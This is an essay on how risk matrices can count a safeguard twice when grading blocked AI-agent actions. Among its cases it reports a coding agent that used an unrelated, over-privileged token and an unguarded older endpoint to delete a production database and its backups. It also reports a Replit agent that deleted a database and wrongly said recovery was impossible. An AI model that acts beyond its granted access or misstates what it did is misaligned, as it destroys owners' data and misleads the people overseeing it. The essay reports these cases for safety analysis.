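# Counting a Safeguard Twice: Severity and Likelihood in Risk Matrices for AI Agents

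## Risk matrices, credible outcomes and safeguards

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records. Suppose a company gives one write access to its customer database so that it can merge duplicate accounts. Partway through, the agent issues a command to delete the whole database. A permission check, software that compares each command with a list of what the agent may do, blocks it. The agent gets an error message, and the customers never notice.

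Someone at the company now has to grade this event. They could fairly describe it as a catastrophe that was unlikely to succeed, because the check was there to block it, or as a trivial event, because it produced only an error message. Grading it as both trivial and unlikely is double counting, because the check gets credit once for keeping the harm small and again for keeping it rare. The event then gets the lowest priority, and nobody reads the log.

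A deletion like the one in the running example happened in April 2026, when a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes how it happened. The agent was working on a task in a staging environment, the practice area that developers keep apart from the live system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token carried permission to do anything, including destroying data, and the agent used it to call an older endpoint (an address where software accepts commands)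 at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. That endpoint lacked the safety check that newer tools have. The backups were on the same volume as the database, so one call removed both. The incident is roughly the running example without the permission check.

The harm to PocketOS is harder to pin down. The OECD summary, which an AI system generated, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway states in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that it restored the data, but PocketOS still lost more than a day. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the database of a user named Lemkin. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, although the agent's messages had stated that a rollback would not work. The realistic harm from a delete command therefore ranges from a temporary loss like these to the permanent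 loss of every customer record, and whoever grades a blocked command has to decide where in that range to put it.

### The grid

A risk matrix is a grid that combines a severity category and a likelihood category into one risk grade. Severity is how bad a named outcome would be, and likelihood is how probable or frequent that same outcome is. According to *Use of the Risk Matrix* (2023) by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, the risk matrix is the most widely used method of assessing safety risk in aviation and some other domains.

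The version below comes from the Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026), a Northern Ireland health service copy of a grid from the NHS's National Patient Safety Agency. Each cell's score is severity multiplied by likelihood. Scores of 1 to 3 are low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high, and 15 to 25 extreme.

| Severity | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
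|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 moderate | 10 high | 15 extreme | 20 extreme | 25 extreme |
| Major (4) | 4 moderate | 8 high | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| Moderate (3) | 3 low | 6 moderate | 9 high | 12 high | 15 extreme |
| Minor (2) | 2 low | 4 moderate | 6 moderate | 8 high | 10 high |
| Negligible (1) | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 moderate | 5 moderate |

Each category has descriptions to help different people grade the same thing consistently. For an interruption to a service, more than a day is moderate, more than a week is major, and permanent loss is catastrophic. PocketOS's 30-hour interruption would therefore score 3, and a permanent loss of service would score 5. On the likelihood axis, "rare" covers things that will probably never happen or recur, and "almost certain" covers things that undoubtedly will.

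Other organisations draw the grid differently. ICAO's example pairs a number for likelihood with a letter for severity, so that 4B means "occasional" and "hazardous", and the two can't be multiplied. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has between three and eight bands. Where the bands are defined numerically, neighbouring ones usually differ by a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of a hundred. The Ministry of Defence recommends using the matrix to sort risks relative to one another and warns against using it to measure any of them absolutely.

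In all of these grids, severity and likelihood must describe the same outcome. The Business Services Organisation heads its likelihood table with the question "What is the likelihood of the consequence occurring?" Its instructions tell the grader to define the risk by the adverse consequence, score how bad that consequence is, and then score how likely it is. ICAO defines both quantities as properties of a hazard's consequence or outcome, and the Ministry of Defence requires an estimate of each for every possible accident.

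The rule is less obvious when one event has several possible outcomes. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a fire, which can cause anything from no harm to several deaths. Suppose that at some site a fire that scorches a wall is likely and minor, which scores 8, and a fire that kills several people is rare and catastrophic, which scores 5. Either pair is a valid entry, and a careful grader might enter both. "Catastrophic and likely" scores 20, but it combines the deaths from one fire with the frequency of another. "Minor and rare" scores 2 and makes the same mistake, but understates the risk. Neither mixed pair describes a fire that anyone at the site expects. For the blocked deletion, the mix that understates the risk combines the severity of the error message with the likelihood of losing the database.

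### What happened, and what could have

When a safeguard has worked, an assessor could base the severity rating on either of two outcomes. The actual outcome is what the event caused, which here was an error message and perhaps half an hour of an engineer's time. The credible outcome is the harm the event could realistically have caused if nothing had stopped it, which here is the loss of the customer database, temporarily or permanently.

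Aviation has a standard wording for this. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance on a method for grading events after the fact, has the grader imagine that the event had escalated into an accident and name the most credible result. ICAO notes that this differs subtly from naming the worst result, which is what people typically do with an ordinary five-by-five grid. For the database, the most credible result would be a PocketOS-sized outage, and the worst would be permanent loss.

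Either choice is very different from grading on the error message. ICAO's matrix guidance lists faults that assessors often find in organisations' risk assessments, and one "standard mistake" is to consider only a harmless consequence and leave out those that could realistically occur. The company still needs the actual outcome to decide whether to notify customers and whether it owes anybody money, but that outcome doesn't measure how dangerous the event was.

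A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Incident* reproduces the definition in ISO 45001, the international standard for workplace safety, which counts a near miss as a kind of incident. Under that definition, an incident is anything at work that "could or does" result in injury or ill health. However, OSHwiki, a workplace safety encyclopedia from the EU's agency for that field, warns that some authors use "incident" only for events that did no harm.

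Writers on AI tend to define incidents differently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agent incidents as events that directly or indirectly cause harm, which excludes a blocked deletion. It also quotes the OECD's definitions, under which an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident is an "AI hazard". This term will confuse aviation readers, because for ICAO a hazard is a condition or an object, such as a contaminated runway, and never an event. Anyone who reviews only incidents in the OECD's sense will miss the blocked deletion.

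### Safeguards, and risk before and after them

A safeguard is anything that stops or limits harm. Some industries call it a barrier, control or protection layer. A blocking safeguard prevents the harmful outcome, as the permission check does when it refuses the delete command. A limiting safeguard makes the outcome smaller, as a spending cap does for an agent that buys things, or as backups on separate storage would have done for PocketOS.

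Risk assessors often grade the same outcome twice, before and after counting the safeguards, and commonly call the results inherent risk and residual risk. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent vs. Residual Risk* defines inherent risk as the level that exists before anyone acts to alter the impact or the likelihood, and residual risk as what remains once the organisation has responded.

Digital.govt.nz's *Find the final risk ratings* describes the New Zealand government's procedure. Assessors start from an initial rating, list the controls already in place, and decide whether each one reduces the impact, the likelihood or both. They then return to the same matrix with the revised ratings. In one example, a control that is highly effective at reducing impact lowers the impact rating to "moderate", which moves the risk from zone 3 to zone 2. In another, a control lowers the likelihood rating to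 "possible", which also moves the risk from zone 3 to zone 2. Because one control may reduce both, a lower rating on each axis does not prove an error.

In the running example, both gradings use the same outcome, the loss of the customer database. Before the assessor counts the permission check, the likelihood of that loss depends on how often the agent issues a command to delete the database. Counting the check makes the loss much less likely but no less severe, because the check doesn't reduce the damage if the database is deleted anyway. A limiting safeguard, such as a good backup, could reduce the severity, but it has to pass its own test before the assessor counts it.

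The definitions of "inherent" and "residual" risk are not settled. The consultancy Risktec complains in *Inherently Confusing* that several of the main risk standards, including ISO 31000, define neither term. Some practitioners use "inherent" for the risk with existing controls in place, and "residual" for the risk that will remain after planned improvements. In that usage, the inherent figure already includes the permission check. An assessor who doesn't know this and lowers the likelihood a step for the check has counted it twice on the likelihood axis, without changing severity. Risktec advises writing down what each term means before starting, which is probably right.

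Risktec describes two further traps that also apply to agents. The first is removing too much when estimating inherent risk. Just as an assessor of a fuel store should not assume that the tank is missing and the fuel is on the floor, an assessor of the agent should not assume that the database has no login. The second is that an assessor who picks a likelihood band by whether something "has occurred in industry" may not know whether the historical record reflects the risk with or without controls. A company whose permission check has always worked has lost no databases to its agent, and that zero already includes the effect of the check. To estimate the risk without the check, the company would have to count the agent's delete commands, in line with Risktec's suggestion to gather data on the initiating event.

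Errors in these grades matter because organisations use the grades to make decisions. ICAO describes event grading as a way to decide whether to investigate an event, and a high value may call for urgent follow-up. The Ministry of Defence uses the matrix to decide which level of management reviews a risk, so that senior people see the main risks without being overloaded. The Business Services Organisation uses the grade to prioritise repairs and to decide whether to accept a risk as it stands. In ICAO's example grid, the lowest band is "acceptable as is", with no further mitigation required. People know this when they fill in the grid, and the Ministry of Defence warns that experts may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny. Near misses matter mostly for what organisations can learn from them, and OSHwiki recommends collecting and analysing them to start corrective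 action before anyone gets hurt. But when a blocked deletion is graded in the lowest band, nobody asks why the agent issued the command or whether the company has an older endpoint, like the one at Railway, with no check on it.

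## How one block is counted twice

Suppose the company's agent tries to delete the customer database, or something equally valuable, f = 10 times a year. Each time, the permission check has a probability p = 0.001 of failing and letting the command through. If the check fails, the company loses H = $10 million. If it holds, the company spends h = $1,000 on an engineer who looks into the error and restarts the job. These figures are illustrative, and p in particular is hard to estimate for a real check, but counting the block twice is the same mistake whatever the values.

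### Two branches

Each attempt ends in one of two ways, and each way has its own frequency and its own cost.

| | The check fails | The check holds |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year | f·p = 0.01 | f·(1 − p) = 9.99 |
| Cost each time | H = $10 million | h = $1,000 |
| Expected cost a year | $100,000 | $9,990 |

The risk is the sum of the two columns:

f·p·H + f·(1 − p)·h = $100,000 + $9,990 = $109,990 a year

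This is a long-run average, and no single year would match it. In most years the company would spend about $10,000 on engineers' time, and roughly once a century it would lose $10 million. About 91% of the total comes from attempts where the check fails, even though it fails on only one attempt in a thousand.

The check affects this sum only through p, which divides the attempts between the columns, and doesn't change H. Analysts studying a limiting safeguard, by contrast, have to measure the likelihood and consequences of several possible outcomes, according to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), a paper on setting reliability targets for safety systems. Backups on separate storage, for example, would split the left-hand column into deletions that the company can undo and deletions that it can't. Each column would still have one frequency and the cost that goes with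 it.

### Two forms of the error

The simplest way to go wrong is to take the frequency from one column and the cost from the other. The rater sees that the event cost $1,000 and writes that down as the severity. Then she considers how likely the harm was, remembers that the check fails only once in a thousand attempts, and writes down f·p. Her estimate is

f·p·h = 10 × 0.001 × $1,000 = $10 a year

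This is the mixed-branch error. The $10 is the frequency of failed checks multiplied by the cost of successful ones. No attempt has both, because the company loses $10 million whenever the check fails. Her figure is about 11,000 times too small.

A more careful rater can make a subtler version. He knows that the deletion could have cost $10 million, so he works out the average cost of an attempt across both branches:

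p·H + (1 − p)·h = $10,000 + $999 = $10,999

There is nothing wrong with this number. Multiplied by ten attempts a year, it gives $109,990, which is correct. But he has entered it under "severity", and under "likelihood" he now enters the frequency of the harmful event, which is f·p, or once in a hundred years. The product is about $110. This is the averaging error, and writing it out shows where the extra credit comes from:

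f·p × [p·H + (1 − p)·h] = f·p²·H + f·p·(1 − p)·h = $100 + $9.99

The p² would be correct for a company with two independent checks between the agent and the database, each failing once in a thousand attempts. Deletions would then get through at a rate of f·p², and the expected loss from them would be $100 a year. The averaging error amounts to assuming a second check that nobody installed.

The averaging error grows as the safeguard improves, because the result is always p times the correct figure. The estimate is ten times too low for a check that fails one time in ten, and a thousand times too low for one that fails one time in a thousand. The rater's error is therefore largest where the company relies most heavily on its safeguard.

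These errors can change what the company does. Suppose a vendor offers a second, independent check for $20,000 a year that would catch nine in ten of the deletions the first one misses. It would cut the expected loss from deletions from $100,000 to $10,000 a year, saving more than four times its price. A company that believed the whole risk was $10 or $110 a year would not buy it.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a formula, FRIESA-K, that multiplies a threat's frequency, its severity and several other factors that increase risk, then divides by a single term, K, for the strength of the controls. The paper puts anything that makes an attack harder or recovery faster only in K, partly to prevent double counting. Severity means the final consequence of a failure path, rather than the sum of the disturbances along the way. For the blocked deletion, severity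 would be the loss of the database, and the permission check would count only in K.

### The same event on the grid

Most organisations grade events by category, without dollar estimates. The Business Services Organisation's grid can be applied to the running example if each category is given a numerical band. The bands below are illustrative and use the usual tenfold spacing.

| Score | Likelihood (times a year) | Severity (cost each time) |
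|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost certain: more than 5 | Catastrophic: more than $5 million |
| 4 | Likely: 0.5 to 5 | Major: $500,000 to $5 million |
| 3 | Possible: 0.05 to 0.5 | Moderate: $50,000 to $500,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely: 0.005 to 0.05 | Minor: $5,000 to $50,000 |
| 1 | Rare: less than 0.005 | Negligible: less than $5,000 |

Ten attempts a year is rated "almost certain", one deletion in a hundred years "unlikely", a $10 million loss "catastrophic" and a $1,000 loss "negligible". The score then depends entirely on whether the rater credits the check under likelihood, severity or both.

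| Credit for the check | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Same pairing in dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Catastrophic (5) | Almost certain (5) | 25, extreme | f·H = $100 million |
| On likelihood | Catastrophic (5) | Unlikely (2) | 10, high | f·p·H = $100,000 |
| On severity | Negligible (1) | Almost certain (5) | 5, moderate | f·h = $10,000 |
| On both | Negligible (1) | Unlikely (2) | 2, low | f·p·h = $10 |

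The score of 25 is for a company with no permission check. The score of 10 is for a deletion that gets past the check, the outcome this company should worry about. The score of 2 comes from the mixed-branch error and doesn't correspond to any outcome.

The 5 does not come from double counting. The rater credited the check once, by grading the error message instead of the deletion, and then correctly noted that the agent triggers this message about ten times a year. Severity and likelihood describe the same outcome, but it is the harmless one. The resulting $10,000 a year is nearly equal to the $9,990 in the right-hand column of the first table and leaves out the $100,000 in the left-hand column. ICAO warns against this mistake of considering only a harmless consequence. A company could eliminate double counting and still have many risks in its register scored 5 that should be scored 10.

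The averaging error can also occur on the grid, where it is harder to spot. An average cost of $10,999 per attempt is "minor", which scores 2. Multiplying that by the score for the frequency of attempts gives 2 × 5 = 10, the same as for the deletion that gets through. Multiplying it by the score for the frequency of failed checks gives 2 × 2 = 4. A reviewer would need to know how the rater arrived at "minor" to notice the error.

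### How a rater slides into it

Raters count a safeguard twice by accident, because each judgement rests on a sound fact. Severity looks low because nothing bad happened, and likelihood looks low because the check has an excellent record. It takes some effort to notice that both facts are about the same check.

A harmless outcome makes it very tempting to dismiss an error, and this has been studied in hospitals. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a qualitative study of incident reporting, includes a nurse's account of a colleague on a busy shift who picks up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, notices, and puts it back. The nurse had been told that this was a near miss and that she should report it, but she said the staff "would drown in paperwork". Her concern is reasonable, but the study also found that the absence of harm to the patient helped staff justify fixing the problem and moving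 on. In another account, about a physician who writes an order in the wrong patient's chart, the speaker went further and said that a mistake the staff have a chance to fix isn't a near miss at all.

Chemical plants have a similar problem. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reviews layer of protection analysis, a method for judging whether a plant has enough independent safeguards against a particular accident, which Bridges and Dowell helped originate. Bridges, Dowell and Massello think plants should report between 20 and 100 near misses for every actual loss, and estimate that they report about 2. If staff don't think an event is worth reporting, they will probably grade it as trivial if made to report it.

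Some guidance tries to counter this by defining severity for events that did no harm. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* defines the severity score as the potential consequences if nobody had intercepted the event, and records separately, as yes or no, whether the event reached the patient. In *PHAs*, an article about common oversights in process hazard analysis, Miller and Lakhani (2025) suggest wording for the record of an earlier incident that injured no one. The team writes down what could reasonably have happened under different circumstances and states that it based the severity rating on that outcome. With either approach, a rater has to imagine the deletion before choosing a severity category.

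The safeguard's good record can also affect severity directly. In a case study on H2tools, a hydrogen safety website, a new process safety coordinator sat in on a hazard analysis at her plant and found that some of the recorded consequences weren't the credible worst case, because the team had assumed that certain safeguards would limit the damage. The team leader argued that these safeguards had never failed, that staff regularly tested and inspected them, and that ignoring them would be unreasonable. The plant had done its analyses this way for years. The team also routinely discarded any scenario that required several failures at once, and no auditor or government inspector had ever challenged that practice.

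A record of never failing is a good reason to give a safeguard credit, but that credit usually goes in the likelihood score. The case study covers only severity, so it isn't a complete example of double counting, but it does show how experienced engineers come to credit safeguards in the severity score. If a team like this one then scored likelihood with the same safeguards in mind, as many methods require, it would count them twice without anyone having made a new decision.

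Sometimes the likelihood scale itself gives credit for the safeguard. VMIA, the state of Victoria's insurance and risk agency, publishes an example scale that describes likelihood partly by the strength of the controls. "Rare" means all the controls are strong, with no known gaps, and "unlikely" means most are strong. Anyone who picks a category from this scale has already credited the permission check, even if they weren't thinking about it. If they also take the severity from an incident recorded as "command blocked, no impact", they credit the check twice.

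In a large organisation, two people might count the block twice between them. The engineer on call fills in the impact, a risk manager later adds the likelihood from an assessment of the controls, and each could defend their own entry.

### How often it happens

Nobody appears to have measured how often raters make this error. The evidence is a clear worked example, experienced practitioners' reports of a closely related error, and a good deal of guidance and software that allows it.

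The worked example comes from JSEasy's *Risk Matrix*, a help page for workplace safety software. The task is to disconnect the electrical supply to a machine. With no controls, the page lists electrocution as "almost certain" and the consequence as a fatality, which gives a rating of 25. Disconnecting and isolating the power first would reduce the likelihood of electrocution to "rare". Any incident after that would probably be minor, possibly a scratch, so the rating falls to 1.

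This rating combines the likelihood of an electrocution with the severity of a scratch. Disconnecting and isolating may be two separate controls, but both keep the worker away from live current, and neither makes a shock less deadly. If someone isolates the wrong circuit, the worker can still die. JSEasy describes "rare" as something that may happen once every five years, so a job that might electrocute someone every five years could get the lowest rating on the grid. If the grid multiplies its scores, as the 25 and the 1 suggest, a rare fatality would score 5.

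The 1 is wrong even if isolation removes the electricity and a scratch is the worst harm left, because the rating should then use the likelihood of a scratch, and people who work on machines get scratched fairly often. The page also presents the mistake as a general rule, stating that a control will reduce the likelihood and that "the control should also reduce the consequence". Users have a reason to count the control on both axes, since they must give the job further consideration if they can't get the rating down into the green area.

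Bridges and colleagues report the same double counting with factors other than safeguards. In layer of protection analysis, some companies define severity by harm to people. To estimate the likelihood that a leak kills someone, their analysts multiply the likelihood of the leak by three probabilities, known as conditional modifiers: that the leak ignites, that someone is nearby, and that the person dies. Other companies define severity by the size and condition of the release, and their severity categories already account for those probabilities. An analyst who multiplies by the modifiers under the second system counts them twice.

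For a corrosion leak of flammable material that stays within a restricted area at a remote site, Bridges and colleagues recommend values including 0.1 for ignition, 0.1 for someone being present and 0.5 for death in a fire outside a protected area. Their product is 0.005, so applying them a second time makes the risk look 200 times smaller than it is.

They say some analysts see that the calculated frequency is too high to meet the company's criterion and add modifiers to "cook" the numbers. They report that they "frequently observe misuse" of conditional modifiers and similar factors, but they give no rate, and the phrase covers several kinds of misuse. They run a consultancy that deals with hundreds of clients, so their observation is some evidence that misuse is common, but it can't replace a count. It also comes from chemical plants, where analysts have far more training in this arithmetic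 than most people who grade software events.

Risk software usually has separate fields for the two axes. Hyperproof's *Risk mitigation* describes compliance software in which a user can give each control one percentage for how much it reduces likelihood and another for how much it reduces impact. According to the page, a control with 30% mitigation reduces the risk by 30%. But if the user enters 30% in both fields, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the risk remains, a reduction of 51%. In the running example, entering 99.9% in both fields would reduce $100 million a year to $100. This is the same as the averaging error, except that it leaves out the small cost of blocked attempts.

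Hyperproof's *Risk health summary example* works through a case in which both axes fall. Likelihood and impact both start at 8, for a risk of 64. Mitigation of 60% lowers the likelihood to 3.2 and mitigation of 80% lowers the impact to 1.6, so the risk ends at 5.12, a 92% reduction. The 60% and the 80% are each sums over a set of controls, so an access check might account for one and a backup for the other, and the result would then be legitimate. The same figures could also come from counting one block twice. The software accepts both entries, so the user has to know whether each control lowers likelihood or impact.

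Protecht, another vendor, also shows reductions in likelihood and consequence separately, and gives an example of overlapping controls. If one control reduces likelihood by 60% and another by 30%, together they reduce it by between 60% and 90%, depending on how much they act on the same cases. The same reasoning would apply to one control scored on both axes. A permission check that makes deletions rarer doesn't also make them less severe, so any severity reduction credited to it would completely overlap with the likelihood reduction.

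Public guidance tends to allow one control to count on both axes, though its examples are generally sound. The Digital.govt.nz procedure allows this, but in each of its three worked examples the control lowers only severity or only likelihood. VMIA says a control's purpose is to reduce one or both. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores the ways an AI benchmark can mislead people, also lets one mitigation lower severity, likelihood or both, and multiplies the results. Counting a control on both axes is not a mistake in itself, since some controls do affect both, as a lower speed limit does for road accidents.

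Scales's *Assessing Control Effectiveness*, a help page for the risk software StartRisk, requires users to rate every control against both likelihood and consequence. This need not lead to double counting, because "no impact" is one of the available ratings. In the page's factory example, machine guards are an excellent control because they should prevent certain accidents every time the machine runs, but their rating for consequence is "no impact". A user who follows the example would rate the permission check the same way.

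People generally get the answer right when they think about one control at a time. In *Assessing residual risk*, an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Barwise argues that a control will typically change either the likelihood or the consequence. Antivirus software makes infection less likely, but it does nothing about the damage from malware that it fails to recognise. In *Consequence and Likelihood after Risk Treatment* (2020), a thread on Advisera's forum, someone building a risk register asked whether cameras and a door lock at a data centre would lower the consequence of a break-in as well as its likelihood. The questioner suspected that they wouldn't, because an intruder who gets past the lock can do the same damage, and the person who replied agreed. A permission check works like the door lock, and the question suggests that having two columns to fill in can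 make even a rater with the right instinct hesitate.

Some established methods also leave little room for this error. Curtin University's *Risk Matrix* has the rater ask "If something did happen what would the IMPACT be?" and only then ask how likely it is with the controls in place. Younes (2016), in *The Good, and Bad, carrying out retrospective HAZOP studies*, describes four hazard and operability studies, or HAZOPs, in which teams go through a plant section by section looking for what could go wrong. The studies covered 674 engineering diagrams at one gas terminal and three offshore sites. For each scenario, the teams took the most severe reasonably foreseeable consequence without mitigation, then counted the protections when they judged the likelihood. Software can also prevent double counting. iGrafx's *Residual risk calculation* combines impact and likelihood into one number and then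 subtracts the controls, so a risk of 12 with a control worth 8 leaves 4. Subtracting scores is crude, but a user has nowhere to enter the same control again.

The error may therefore be uncommon among trained analysts. *Common Mistakes When Conducting a HAZOP and How to Avoid Them*, by Trujillo, Kessler and Gaither, lists thirteen mistakes, and double credit isn't among them. The closest is skipping part of the analysis on the grounds that safeguards already protect against the worst consequence. Bridges and colleagues think the chemical industry tends to overestimate risk, partly because teams assume the worst case whenever a control system fails. But double counting would be hard for either group to see, because a score of 2 looks the same whether or not the rater reached it correctly. Measuring how often it happens would require a sample of risk registers that name the control behind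 each reduction, and many registers record only the scores before and after.

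## Why risk matrices do not catch the error

A risk matrix gives a grade to every pair of severity and likelihood categories, even a pair that describes nothing that could happen. Researchers have criticised matrices since the 2000s, mostly for ranking risks badly even when raters fill them in correctly. These faults don't cause double counting, but they help explain why a double-counted entry can stay in a risk register without looking odd.

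### Compressed and reversed rankings

Most later critics of risk matrices build on the objections in Cox (2008), *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%, partly because it gives the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. A matrix can also give a higher rating to a smaller risk, and its categories are a poor basis for deciding which countermeasures to fund. When the consequences are uncertain, nobody can categorise severity objectively, so two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways.

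Range compression makes double counting look like a small mistake. In the running example, the mixed-branch error made the dollar estimate about 11,000 times too small, but it only moved the grid score from 10 to 2. A reviewer who sees a 2 where she expected a 10 may attribute it to a colleague's optimism. If she saw a risk of $10 a year next to a $10 million database, she would probably ask where the figure came from.

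*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reproduces a small example of Cox's reversed rankings. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. A two-by-two grid splits each axis at 0.5 into low and high. It rates a hazard "low" if both values are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose that worse hazards are rarer, so that frequency = z − severity. Setting z at 0.75 gives hazards like these.

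| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Rating | Risk (severity × frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Hazard B has the lowest rating and the highest risk. Along the whole line, every "medium" hazard has a risk below 0.125 and every "low" one has a risk of at least 0.125. Someone who used the ratings to pick the riskier of a medium and a low hazard would be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. This is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such risks.

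Blocked events probably follow this pattern, because the worst actions get the strongest safeguards. A company adding permission checks will start with the command that deletes the customer database, and may never add one to the command that reformats a report. Vatanpour and colleagues argue more generally that risk management has made hazards with serious consequences rarer, so they expect severity and frequency to move in opposite directions in many, if not most, settings where people use matrices.

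Hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid, but the reversal can also happen on the five-by-five grid in the running example. Suppose the permission check is better than before and fails once in 2,500 attempts. With ten attempts a year, a deletion gets through 0.004 times a year, which is "rare". A rare catastrophe scores 5, and its expected cost is $40,000 a year. The same agent also makes six unchecked refunds to the wrong customers each year, at $6,000 each. That risk is "minor" and "almost certain", so it scores 10, although it costs only $36,000 a year. The rater has scored both entries correctly. A manager who reads many registers like this one will be used to seeing well-guarded catastrophes ranked below frequent minor losses, so a deletion scored even lower because someone counted the check twice won't stand out much.

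It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that a blood transfusion can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). About one donor in a million had HIV, which was in the top severity category, while three in ten had TT virus, which was in the bottom one. The "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. But the twelve real infections didn't produce a clear reversal between categories. Vatanpour and colleagues found one only after fitting a curve to the data and generating extra points from it. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in scope, and advised against abandoning matrices wholesale.

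### Scores that depend on the numbering

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices and showed how to use them. In 25 of these papers a higher number meant a worse or more likely outcome, and in the other five a lower number did. Thomas and colleagues show that this choice can change the ranking, using three things that can go wrong while drilling a well. The scores and midpoint losses below are theirs, and the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the midpoint loss.

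| Outcome | Probability | Midpoint loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe losses of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
| Well-control problems | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

With the more common numbering, a blowout ranks last, although its expected loss is about twice that of either of the other outcomes. Reversing the numbering ranks it first. Thomas and colleagues also found that small changes to the category boundaries could reorder the three outcomes.

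Scoring a register twice, once with 5 as the worst and once with 1, and looking closely at any entry whose rank changes would not catch the double-counted deletion. With 5 as the worst, it scores 2, and only a score of 1 would be lower. With 1 as the worst, "negligible" is 5 and "unlikely" is 4, so it scores 20, and only a 25 would have lower priority. Because it is one step from the bottom on both scales, it looks more stable than the drilling risks, even though their scores come from real pairs of probabilities and losses.

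*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) also criticizes the numbers. An ordinal scale, such as school grades or finishing positions in a race, ranks things without fixing the distances between them. Addition and multiplication are undefined on such a scale, so a score of 6 from multiplying 3 by 2 has no clear meaning. Krisper compares this to multiplying the words "high" and "moderate".

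He uses an example from Cox and colleagues to show what can go wrong. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating. The first leak would be a medium risk because an ounce counts as negligible, while the second would be a high risk. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

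Anyone can check the fuel ratings, because they can measure pounds per week. A score of 2 for the blocked deletion has no unit, so a reviewer can't compare it with anything outside the grid. To check it, she would have to go back to the severity and likelihood categories and ask what each one described.

Krisper makes another point that is closer to the cause of double counting. General risk methods tend to use up to three factors: impact, probability and control. Many leave out control, on the grounds that a lower probability or impact can represent it. A matrix with two axes therefore has no separate place for the permission check. The rater has to include it in one axis or the other, and the finished entry doesn't record which axis she used, or whether she used both.

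Some methods do have a third factor. Failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank the ways a product can fail, multiplies severity by other ratings, including one for how easily someone can detect the failure. Krisper objects that better detection can cut the product of these ratings dramatically without reducing the hazard. For the blocked deletion, a third factor would give the rater an obvious place to account for the check, but she could mistakenly lower the other two ratings as well and count the check three times.

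### Raters who disagree

A second opinion may not reliably catch double counting, because evidence suggests that careful people often give the same event different grades. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt trace the disagreement to differences in worldview and belief, and to social and psychological factors that raters seldom acknowledge.

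Their choice of leisure as a subject may exaggerate the problem, since people hold strong views about how much risk is acceptable in leisure. But the hosts of the podcast The Safety of Work discuss a similar result for projects within one organisation, where every project's scores varied widely even without the outliers.

Written definitions don't seem to make people interpret likelihood terms consistently. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Budescu and others in which the guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 0.9. Participants still took the phrase to mean anything from 0.43 to 0.99.

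Raters ordinarily disagree so much that nobody would be surprised if one scored the blocked deletion 10 and another scored it 2. They might well compromise on 6, which would leave part of the error in place. Their scores alone wouldn't reveal the double counting. To measure it, a researcher would have to show many raters the same blocked event and ask each of them which outcome they had in mind when choosing the severity, and which when choosing the likelihood.

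### The case for the matrix

Julian Talbot, one of the most persistent defenders of risk matrices, carries out security risk assessments and helped to build risk software that uses matrices. In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) agrees with most of the findings by Cox and by Thomas and colleagues, but thinks that they tested badly designed grids on badly defined risks. He thinks no tool could rate "blowout" well, because it is an event with many possible causes and consequences. He also thinks that multiplying the severity and likelihood scores makes a matrix likely to fail, that good assessors combine the matrix with other evidence, and that critics rarely suggest an alternative for mundane jobs such as planning a trip. Cox did not reject matrices outright, but advised people to use them with caution and to explain the judgements behind them.

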